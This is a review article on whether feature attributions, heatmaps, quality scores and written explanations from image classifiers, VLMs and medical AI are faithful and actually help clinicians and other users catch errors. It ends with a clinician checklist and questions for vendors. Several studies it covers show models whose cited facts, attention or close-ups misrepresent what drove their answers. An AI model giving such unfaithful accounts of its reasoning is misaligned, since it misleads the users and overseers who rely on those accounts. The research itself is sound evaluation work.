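An unfaithful attribution map can hide the feature a model relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier learned to label the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using those words. Yet they received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text, so someone looking at the attention map would not have seen that the classifier depended on them.

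### Older experiments with image classifiers

Two experiments from 2021 compared automatic scores for heatmaps with how well people did using the heatmaps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half of them judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the others judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs from the predicted category.

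The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the photographs. In half of these cases, the researchers had caused the error with tiny changes to the image.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

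Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the classifier's label. The main-object map came from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object and has no information about the classifier, so it could match what the classifier used only by coincidence. People did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM, and on dogs they did significantly better with it than with extremal perturbation.

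Explanations tended to make people agree with the classifier's wrong labels for the altered dog photographs. The comparison group saw the label and confidence without an explanation, so this is direct evidence that explanations can make people accept more errors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often marked a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature mattered.

Heatmaps seem to have helped on unaltered ImageNet photographs. After adjusting the results to match how often the classifier is right in practice, Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy of up to 88.8% with heatmaps, compared with 84.8% with confidence alone. The classifier is usually right on such photographs, so part of this gain could come from people accepting more of its answers.

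Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people were more accurate on photographs whose heatmaps had higher automatic scores. The scores were the pointing game, intersection over union, and a pass mark based on intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. The highest accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

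All three scores compare a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object, so these results are often relevant to claims about "good" heatmaps but not to claims about faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the scores only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes belonged to the true label. The correlations therefore show that better-placed heatmaps did little to make people accept right answers, and give no information about wrong ones. The correlations may also be too low, because as few as two people judged some combinations of photograph and heatmap. With so few judgements, luck has a large effect on the accuracy for each photograph, which pulls correlations towards zero.

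Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did measure faithfulness, and also tested whether heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of about 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Some people saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. They scored each heatmap method by dividing people's accuracy after studying with its heatmaps by people's accuracy after studying without heatmaps, combined over the three rounds.

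One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, a shortcut like the chest drain. Heatmaps greatly helped people predict its output. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted it correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied none. Heatmaps also helped somewhat when people had to learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart.

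No method helped with a classifier that confused red foxes with kit foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier used but not what it detected there. Heatmaps were indeed less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike. The skin fold poses the same problem, because a highlight on the top of the lung doesn't show that the model mistook skin for the edge of the lung.

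Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness as 1 minus each method's deletion score, so higher was better. The relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful for huskies and leaves. This is evidence against choosing a heatmap method by its deletion score alone, but it comes from only six methods and three sets of images. None of the methods worked on one of those sets. The comparison also uses each method's average, so it doesn't show whether a more faithful map is more useful than a less faithful one from the same method.

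Predicting a classifier's output is also different from judging whether it is right. Someone who learned that a classifier labels every animal in snow a wolf could predict its errors and would know to distrust some of its answers. But the experiment didn't ask participants to accept or reject answers. Neither of these experiments directly tests whether people accept fewer errors when explanations have higher faithfulness scores.

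### Scores for people who cannot see the image

*Believing without Seeing* (He et al.) comes closer to testing trust in a VLM, although the scores it tests do not measure faithfulness. It also studies an unusual situation, because the researchers wanted to help people who rely on a VLM because they can't see the image, such as blind users. These users can't check a written explanation against the image, so the researchers tested whether an automatic quality score could help.

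One score, visual fidelity, is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model can confirm. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions about these details and also answered them. Experts checked 210 of these questions and judged that about 95% fitted the explanation and image, and that about 95% of GPT-4o's answers were right. But GPT-4o agreed only moderately with experts on whether whole explanations were accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

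The other score, contrastiveness, measures how well an explanation rules out the other possible answers. Software first hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. It then turns each answer into a statement, such as "the photo reflects noon", and a language model estimates the probability that the remaining explanation implies that statement. The score is

contrastiveness = P(explanation implies the chosen answer) ÷ Σ P(explanation implies each possible answer)

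For the photograph that a VLM wrongly said was taken at noon, these probabilities were 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, with almost nothing for morning or dawn. Contrastiveness was about 0.57 because the explanation did little to rule out afternoon, the correct answer. Multiplying this by the visual fidelity score of 0.50 gives a combined score of about 0.29, low enough to be a useful warning.

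### Do the scores track right answers?

He and colleagues applied these scores to answers from three VLMs (LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o) on three sets of questions. A-OKVQA tests everyday knowledge about photographs, VizWiz contains questions from blind people about their own pictures, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects. The researchers calculated two measures. Discriminability is the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Expected calibration error groups answers with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of right answers:

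calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average score|

A score is well calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right. The table shows averages over all the models and questions.

| Score | Discriminability (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation implies the answer | 0.100 | 0.347 |
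| Whether it adds new information | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Whether it agrees with common sense | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of visual fidelity and contrastiveness | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness | 0.161 | 0.234 |

He et al. conclude that their scores track correctness better than the older ones. This is true of the combined scores, but visual fidelity alone has about the same calibration error as the older common-sense score. Visual fidelity's error was especially high on MMMU-Pro (0.501), probably because a VLM can describe a diagram accurately and still reason badly about it.

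Some high scores for wrong answers came from a faulty answer key. GPT-4o identified one VizWiz photograph as "downtown Toronto", which was marked wrong because the key expected something like "tall buildings". An expert checked 20 answers from each model that were marked wrong but had explanations with visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of GPT-4o's acceptable but only 3 of LLaVA's. The other 17 LLaVA answers were real errors whose explanations, according to the score, described the image accurately. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the errors that misled clinicians were the ones with accurate explanations.

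### Did the scores help people judge answers?

In the main user study, each person judged ten of LLaVA's answers, five right and five wrong, using the question, the answer and the explanation. They could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they were unsure. Each condition had thirty people, which gave 300 judgements per condition for A-OKVQA.

According to He and colleagues, the product score raised accuracy, excluding "unsure" responses, from 59.1% to 70.2% and cut the false acceptance rate (belief in wrong answers) from 60.7% to 45.3%. They report these changes as 11.1% and 15.4%, which are percentage points. The relative changes are about 19% and 25%.

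The table shows the main results for A-OKVQA. The acceptance rates for right answers are calculated from other rates in the paper. The last column gives discrimination (d′), calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 60.7% | 59.1% | 0.52 |
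| A random score | 69.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Visual fidelity | 82.7% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 0.72 |
| Visual fidelity, in words | 80.0% | 45.3% | 68.6% | 0.96 |
| Contrastiveness | 84.7% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 0.85 |
| Product of the two | 81.3% | 45.3% | 70.2% | 1.01 |

Showing people a random score cut false acceptance by ten points, about two thirds as much as the product score did. But it also made them accept fewer right answers, so they were no better at telling right from wrong. With the product score, people rejected more errors without rejecting more right answers, as we would expect if their trust were better placed. If the experiment had reported only false acceptance, the random score would have looked useful.

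Showing visual fidelity as a number cut false acceptance by only two points. It worked much better to show people a few of the details the second model had confirmed and a few it had not. People could then see which part of an explanation was doubtful, and the answer might depend on that part. For VizWiz, the false acceptance rate was 55.3% with the explanation alone, 44.7% with the visual fidelity number and 42.0% with the details in words.

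He and colleagues also showed four of the scores under the same label, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of its name. People tended to be more accurate with scores that had lower calibration error, which accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy. This makes sense, because people can use a score that tracks right answers to decide which answers to accept. However, with only four scores, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

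The main study had no group that saw answers without explanations, but a second study asked people to judge each answer before and after they read the explanation. Across its seven groups for A-OKVQA, people gave a definite judgement about 29% of the time when they saw only the answer, and about 76% of the time after they read the explanation. The share of definite judgements that were right hardly changed, from about 59% to 61%, so wrong judgements rose from about 12% of all responses to 30%. These include rejections of right answers as well as acceptance of wrong ones.

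In the second study, quality scores raised accuracy only to about 63%. The gain was larger in the main study, but the second study didn't include the product score, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that the benefit depends on which score people see.

Visual fidelity gave these participants a comparison with the image that they couldn't make themselves, but a clinician looking at a scan can often check directly whether a described shadow is there. Visual fidelity also wouldn't expose a shortcut. If a VLM relied on a chest drain but described the patient's ribs accurately, its explanation could have perfect visual fidelity without being at all faithful.

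### When faithfulness is higher for wrong answers

A faithfulness score could still help users if right answers usually had more faithful explanations than wrong ones. An experiment with medical text found the opposite. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and named the clinical facts behind it. The researchers then removed those facts from the question one at a time and asked again:

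causal faithfulness = (cited facts whose removal changed the answer) ÷ (all cited facts)

In one case, a model cited five facts about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Leaving out the facial abnormalities did not change its answer, but leaving out the heart defect did. Three of the five facts changed the answer when removed, so the faithfulness score was 0.60.

The average faithfulness score was only 0.233, and it was lower for right answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). All six models showed this pattern, although for one of them the difference could be chance. MiniMax, for example, scored 0.09 when it was right and 0.41 when it was wrong. If users took a high score as a reason to trust an answer, they would tend to trust wrong answers more than right ones.

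Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then name plausible facts. A less worrying explanation is that an unsure model may change its answer after almost any edit, so irrelevant facts will sometimes seem to have mattered. If a model changes its answer 20% of the time for no particular reason, about one in five irrelevant facts will count as a cause. The data fit this explanation, because causal faithfulness was higher when models gave less consistent answers to the same question (rank correlation −0.466 between consistency and faithfulness). Models are probably also less consistent on questions they get wrong.

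Easy questions can cause the reverse problem, as can a scan that shows a disease in several places. If five symptoms all point to the same disease, a model may use and cite all five and still score zero. Scores were lowest on the questions that most models got right. This result shows that the score is a poor guide to which answers are right, but it doesn't establish that explanations of right answers are less faithful.

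VLMs can also answer correctly while showing the wrong visual evidence. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. A user could easily take those close-ups for the evidence behind the answer. When they replaced each close-up with one from a different part of the image and let the model finish its reasoning, accuracy hardly changed and sometimes rose slightly. Accuracy changed much more when they inserted mistakes into the written reasoning instead.

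The models still had the whole image, so they could have found the answer without the close-up. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because a right answer that becomes wrong cancels out a wrong one that becomes right. Even so, the experiment suggests that a user shouldn't infer from a correct answer that the close-up beside it was the reason.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer each question from the close-ups alone, and counted the close-ups as sufficient if it answered correctly. They treat sufficiency as part of faithfulness, but the test checks whether the close-ups support the correct answer, so a model that faithfully showed the misleading patch behind its error would fail. A correlation between such a score and accuracy would be unsurprising, because accuracy is part of the score's definition.

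### Faithful explanations and a model's future behaviour

The best argument for faithful explanations is that they help people anticipate what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model would read a short description of a patient, answer whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

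The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37% for every model tested, so the explanations contained information about how the models behaved.

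Much of that information was also available in other models' explanations, though. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell even less for the other families. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore remained with explanations that could not describe the original model's own process, perhaps because different models use similar criteria. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

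Some explanations did harm. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

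The experiment used text descriptions, and language models rather than people made the predictions. It also defined faithfulness as the ability to improve predictions, so it could not test whether explanations that are faithful by another measure, such as deletion, are more useful. The husky experiment by Colin and colleagues is better evidence about human users, and it also found a large benefit when the classifier relied on a simple shortcut.

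Users who can predict a model's behavior can place their trust better over a series of cases. A clinician who has repeatedly seen a faithful map mark a chest drain can expect the model to report a pneumothorax in the next recovered patient with a drain, and can discount that report even without a map. But the clinician could see many maps that mark the top of the lung and still not learn when the model will mistake a skin fold for a pneumothorax, because the maps would look the same when the model is correct.

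## How should a clinician use a highlighted region?

A highlight is most useful to a clinician as a suggestion of where to look again. Its position doesn't establish that the suggested disease is present, as with the skin fold that looked like a pneumothorax. The chest X-ray audits also give little reason to think it shows what the model used.

Radiologists described a similar limit in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), which tested software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch errors in them, but did not let them check how the software had used the lesions to determine a stage.

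### One chest X-ray, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man comes to hospital with a cough and breathlessness. A VLM reports pneumonia on his chest X-ray, with a heatmap highlighting the lower right lung. The clinician could handle this result in four steps, although no experiment seems to have tested all four together.

The clinician first reads the X-ray with the AI's answer and heatmap hidden, and notes a hazy patch low in the right lung but is unsure of the cause. Xu and colleagues tested this order with skin photographs and found no clear effect on final accuracy. It is still worth doing here because the clinician needs an independent finding to compare with the highlight.

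**The clinician should then compare the highlight with that finding.** Here the heatmap covers the same patch, but this does not add support for a diagnosis of pneumonia. If the heatmap had covered an area where the clinician saw nothing, they should look there again. If it had covered a technician's marker at the edge of the film, they should give the AI's answer less weight, though it might still be right. The evidence for this step is indirect, because Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians rejected more wrong advice when the heatmap was poor, but did not test whether following such a step would help.

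**A clinician can ask which other diagnoses fit the same region.** Pneumonia, a collapsed part of the lung and fluid can all make this area look hazy. In this patient, the right half of the diaphragm is raised and the heart has shifted slightly towards the patch, which suggests collapse. Most of that evidence is outside the coloured area, so a clinician who examined only the highlight would have little basis for choosing between the diagnoses. This step is inferred from the ambiguity of highlights, and nobody appears to have tested it.

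A clinician should also search outside the highlighted region, because the AI may have missed something there, such as a small nodule near the left collarbone. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers of CT scans reported that the AI had marked the most concerning nodule in 89% of cancer cases in the United States and 75% in Japan, and had missed it in the rest.

People also tend to stop searching after they find one abnormality, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. In *Visual Analysis of Panoramic Radiographs among Pediatric Dental Residents Using Eye-Tracking Technology*, 23 of 30 trainee dentists working without AI did this on one X-ray. A highlight shows the clinician a first abnormality immediately, so it could plausibly make the problem worse.

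### Do boxes stop radiologists from searching?

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the last step. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, and read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had deliberately left out some boxes and placed incorrect ones on structures that people often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs. The table shows each radiologist's accuracy without boxes, then with them. Its third row comes from subtracting the lesions found in the first two groups from each radiologist's total.

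| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a lesion, correctly boxed | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| 12 with a lesion and no box | 58.3% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 58.3% |
| 12 with a lesion, but a box elsewhere | 58.3% → 75.0% | 66.7% → 0% | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| 12 with no lesion and a wrong box | 100% → 91.7% | 58.3% → 16.7% | 100% → 83.3% |
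| 48 with no lesion and no box | 93.8% → 72.9% | 64.6% → 97.9% | 95.8% → 87.5% |

Correct boxes helped all three radiologists. On the lesion-free X-rays with a wrong box, their total errors rose from 5 of 36 to 13 of 36, and in 10 of those 13 the radiologist had adopted the box. But the box was both the AI's advice and its highlight, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Radiologist 2 accepted most of the wrong boxes and missed most of the lesions that had no box. The other two were no worse at finding unboxed lesions when boxes were shown. On the correctly boxed X-rays, Radiologist 2 typically took about 5 seconds and looked at about half of the lung area, while the others took 13 to 15 seconds and looked at about three quarters or more. This fits the advice to search the whole image, but three people are too few to show that a wider search would have helped Radiologist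 2 avoid these errors.

When the boxes were correct, radiologists spent an average of 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray than without boxes and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Some of this may be due to inexperience with the task, because everyone read the X-rays with boxes first. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate.

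Searching more of the image doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice an abnormality either. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* found a strong association between how much of an image readers cover and how often they correctly identify nodules, but readers can look directly at something and fail to notice it. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching CT images for nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla, even though eye tracking showed that they had looked at it. Searching harder may also produce false alarms. Radiologists 1 and 3 made more errors on clean X-rays in the session with boxes, even when the X-ray itself had no box.

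### Making it cheaper to check

A busy clinician may skip some of these steps. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from it. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In simplified form, a person checks when

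q × B > C

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the value of avoiding an error, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI picks the exit of a maze and is wrong 20% of the time, and a person would spend 100 seconds to avoid an error. Checking each answer is then worth up to 20 seconds. The times below are invented.

| Maze and explanation | Time needed to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
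| Large maze, answer alone | 90 seconds | Accepts the answer |
| Large maze, path drawn on it | 15 seconds | Checks |
| Large maze, path described in words | 60 seconds | Accepts the answer |
| Small maze, answer alone | 10 seconds | Checks |

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments with 731 online participants, using an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path drawn than when they saw the answer alone. The drawn path made no clear difference in medium mazes or in small ones, which anyone can check without it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size.

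Making the error obvious helped even more. In a version where the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted fewer errors when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These experiments are good evidence that explanations do not always increase acceptance of errors. But anyone can verify the answer to a maze from the path alone, by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A clinician cannot verify a finding from a heatmap on an X-ray in the same way, because the highlighted patch can look abnormal even when the finding is absent.

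By this argument, medical highlights should help most with findings that are hard to locate, such as a small nodule or a fine fracture. A highlight should save little effort with a large hazy area, because the clinician can already see it and the hard part is deciding what caused it. These predictions follow from the maze experiments, but no one seems to have tested them on scans.

### Answers taken only from the highlighted region

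Other designs, such as the heatmap shown with text in the chest X-ray experiment and the quality scores tested by He and colleagues, try to help users catch errors more directly. A more radical approach stops the model from using anything outside the highlight when it writes its answer.

CoExVQA, the system in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, answers questions about documents. It first produces a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. It crops the page to that box and reads the answer from the crop alone, so the box is part of how the system produces its answer rather than a separate estimate of what the model used.

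In the user test, 17 people, 11 of them students, each judged the same six answers. They accepted 88% of the four right answers and only 9% of the two wrong ones, or about three of 34 judgements. The result is encouraging but may depend heavily on which two errors the researchers chose. The test also had no comparison group without highlights, and people who could see the document might have caught the errors anyway.

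This system's errors often come with a visibly misplaced box. In a separate test on about 5,000 questions, the box covered on average 70% of the correct answer's location when the system was right and 13% when it was wrong. Some errors were harder to spot. When one question asked for a name in a letter, the system boxed a line about Virginia Slims cigarettes instead of "PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A." at the top of the page. In another case, it boxed the right figure in a table but read 10,596 as 10,646, a mistake a user can catch by reading the number in the box.

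A clinician cannot read a diagnosis off a patch of lung in the same way. Cropping would also hide useful evidence, such as the raised diaphragm in the invented case. It would not rule out shortcuts either, because CoExVQA uses the whole page to place the box. A medical version could place the box on the top of the lung because of a chest drain elsewhere on the film, and the clinician would then see a crop without the drain.

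The restriction also reduces accuracy. On one large set of questions, CoExVQA answered 61% correctly, compared with 80% for a conventional model of the same family, although the conventional model processed the page in finer detail.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Written explanations usually give reasons for the answer the model has already given. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people judge an answer better when they also see the case against it. The study used text problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

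Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones from the language model DeepSeek R1. Depending on the condition, they saw the answers alone or with the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

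false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Unlike the false acceptance rate, this leaves out the wrong answers that people rejected. The last column gives discrimination (d′).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
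| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the lowest rates of both false trust and false acceptance. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that, because people who saw the reasoning trace had about the same d′ and the same total accuracy (60.4%). Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest with no explanation.

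Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and the rise was just 3.8 percentage points, or about four judgements. The 7.3-point drop with arguments for and against is also uncertain. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, an approximate 95% interval runs from a 21-point drop to a 7-point rise.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right, so a hospital could not apply these rates to its own system. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, false trust with the answer alone would fall from 47% to about 9%.

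People called the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides and 56.5% for reasoning traces, but it was not the format that best protected them against errors. Expertise may matter too. People who said they already knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, but 61.5% when they also saw arguments for and against it. Those figures probably come from few judgements, but they are a reason not to assume that specialists would benefit.

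A medical version might list the X-ray findings that count for and against pneumonia, which would help the clinician start considering other diagnoses. The experiment involved neither images nor clinicians, so we don't know whether such a list would reduce errors.

### Showing where the model is uncertain

Another option is to colour the image by how certain the model is instead of by what supposedly influenced it. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to compare the two. The surgeons saw a still image from pituitary tumour surgery in which an AI had outlined nearby structures. The researchers added five kinds of explanation and asked how satisfying, detailed, useful and understandable each was, and how well it showed the AI's accuracy.

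| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

Saliency maps came last in these ratings, and Khan and colleagues call them the least effective technique overall. When surgeons ranked the explanations by preference, the similar images came last and saliency maps second last. Surgeons did not significantly prefer either to the outlines alone.

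Their comments partly explain this. Surgeons wanted to know which borders between structures were uncertain, so they could take more care there or check with another instrument. Several found the saliency map hard to act on because it did not show whether the outline was reliable. One complained that it emphasised obvious anatomy over the border areas that are most dangerous in surgery. But the researchers had drawn the map by hand as an illustration, so that complaint applies to the drawing, not to a real model's output.

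Khan and colleagues did not test whether any display helped surgeons catch errors, so their ratings show only what surgeons want. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinicians ranked written explanations first even though these led them to accept more errors. A certainty map could also mislead surgeons if the model were confident and wrong. One surgeon worried about treating a score of 80 as good enough only because the other scores were lower. Khan and colleagues mention later simulations suggesting that displays of certainty may help surgeons better judge when to trust the model.

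### What to ask a vendor

Published research can't tell a hospital whether a particular product's highlights will help its staff. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with AI that gave no explanation. Matsumoto and colleagues argue that vendors should tell radiologists how a display may affect their reading. The experiments so far suggest asking for five things in particular:

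- **False acceptance rates with and without the highlight.** Both groups of readers should see the AI's answer, so that the highlight is the only difference. The vendor should also report acceptance of right answers, since readers who reject everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero.
- **Readers like the hospital's own.** Results from breast radiologists may not apply to a junior doctor in an emergency department at night.
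- **Separate results for false alarms and missed findings.** A highlight might help readers dismiss a false alarm and also make them less likely to find a lesion that the AI missed.
- **Localisation tests for right and wrong answers.** If highlights match experts' marks about equally often for both, readers will get little warning from their position.
- **Occlusion tests on similar scans.** The highlighted region should affect the answer more than other regions of the same size. CheXagent's results differed between two sets of X-rays, so the images should resemble the hospital's own.

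The hospital should also ask how many wrong answers the readers judged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of wrong answers. For a rise from 40% to 50%, this comes to about 385 in each condition, and somewhat more in practice because each reader judges many scans. Kayser and colleagues had about 510. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a vendor would need nearly 4,000 ordinary readings per condition to collect 385 errors, so it will probably include extra errors on purpose. The hospital would then have to work out total accuracy from the separate acceptance rates and the AI's error rate on its own scans.

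Good localisation and occlusion results would not make up for a higher false acceptance rate. If readers accept more errors with the highlight and do little better when the model is right, the hospital should ask whether it can turn the highlight off.
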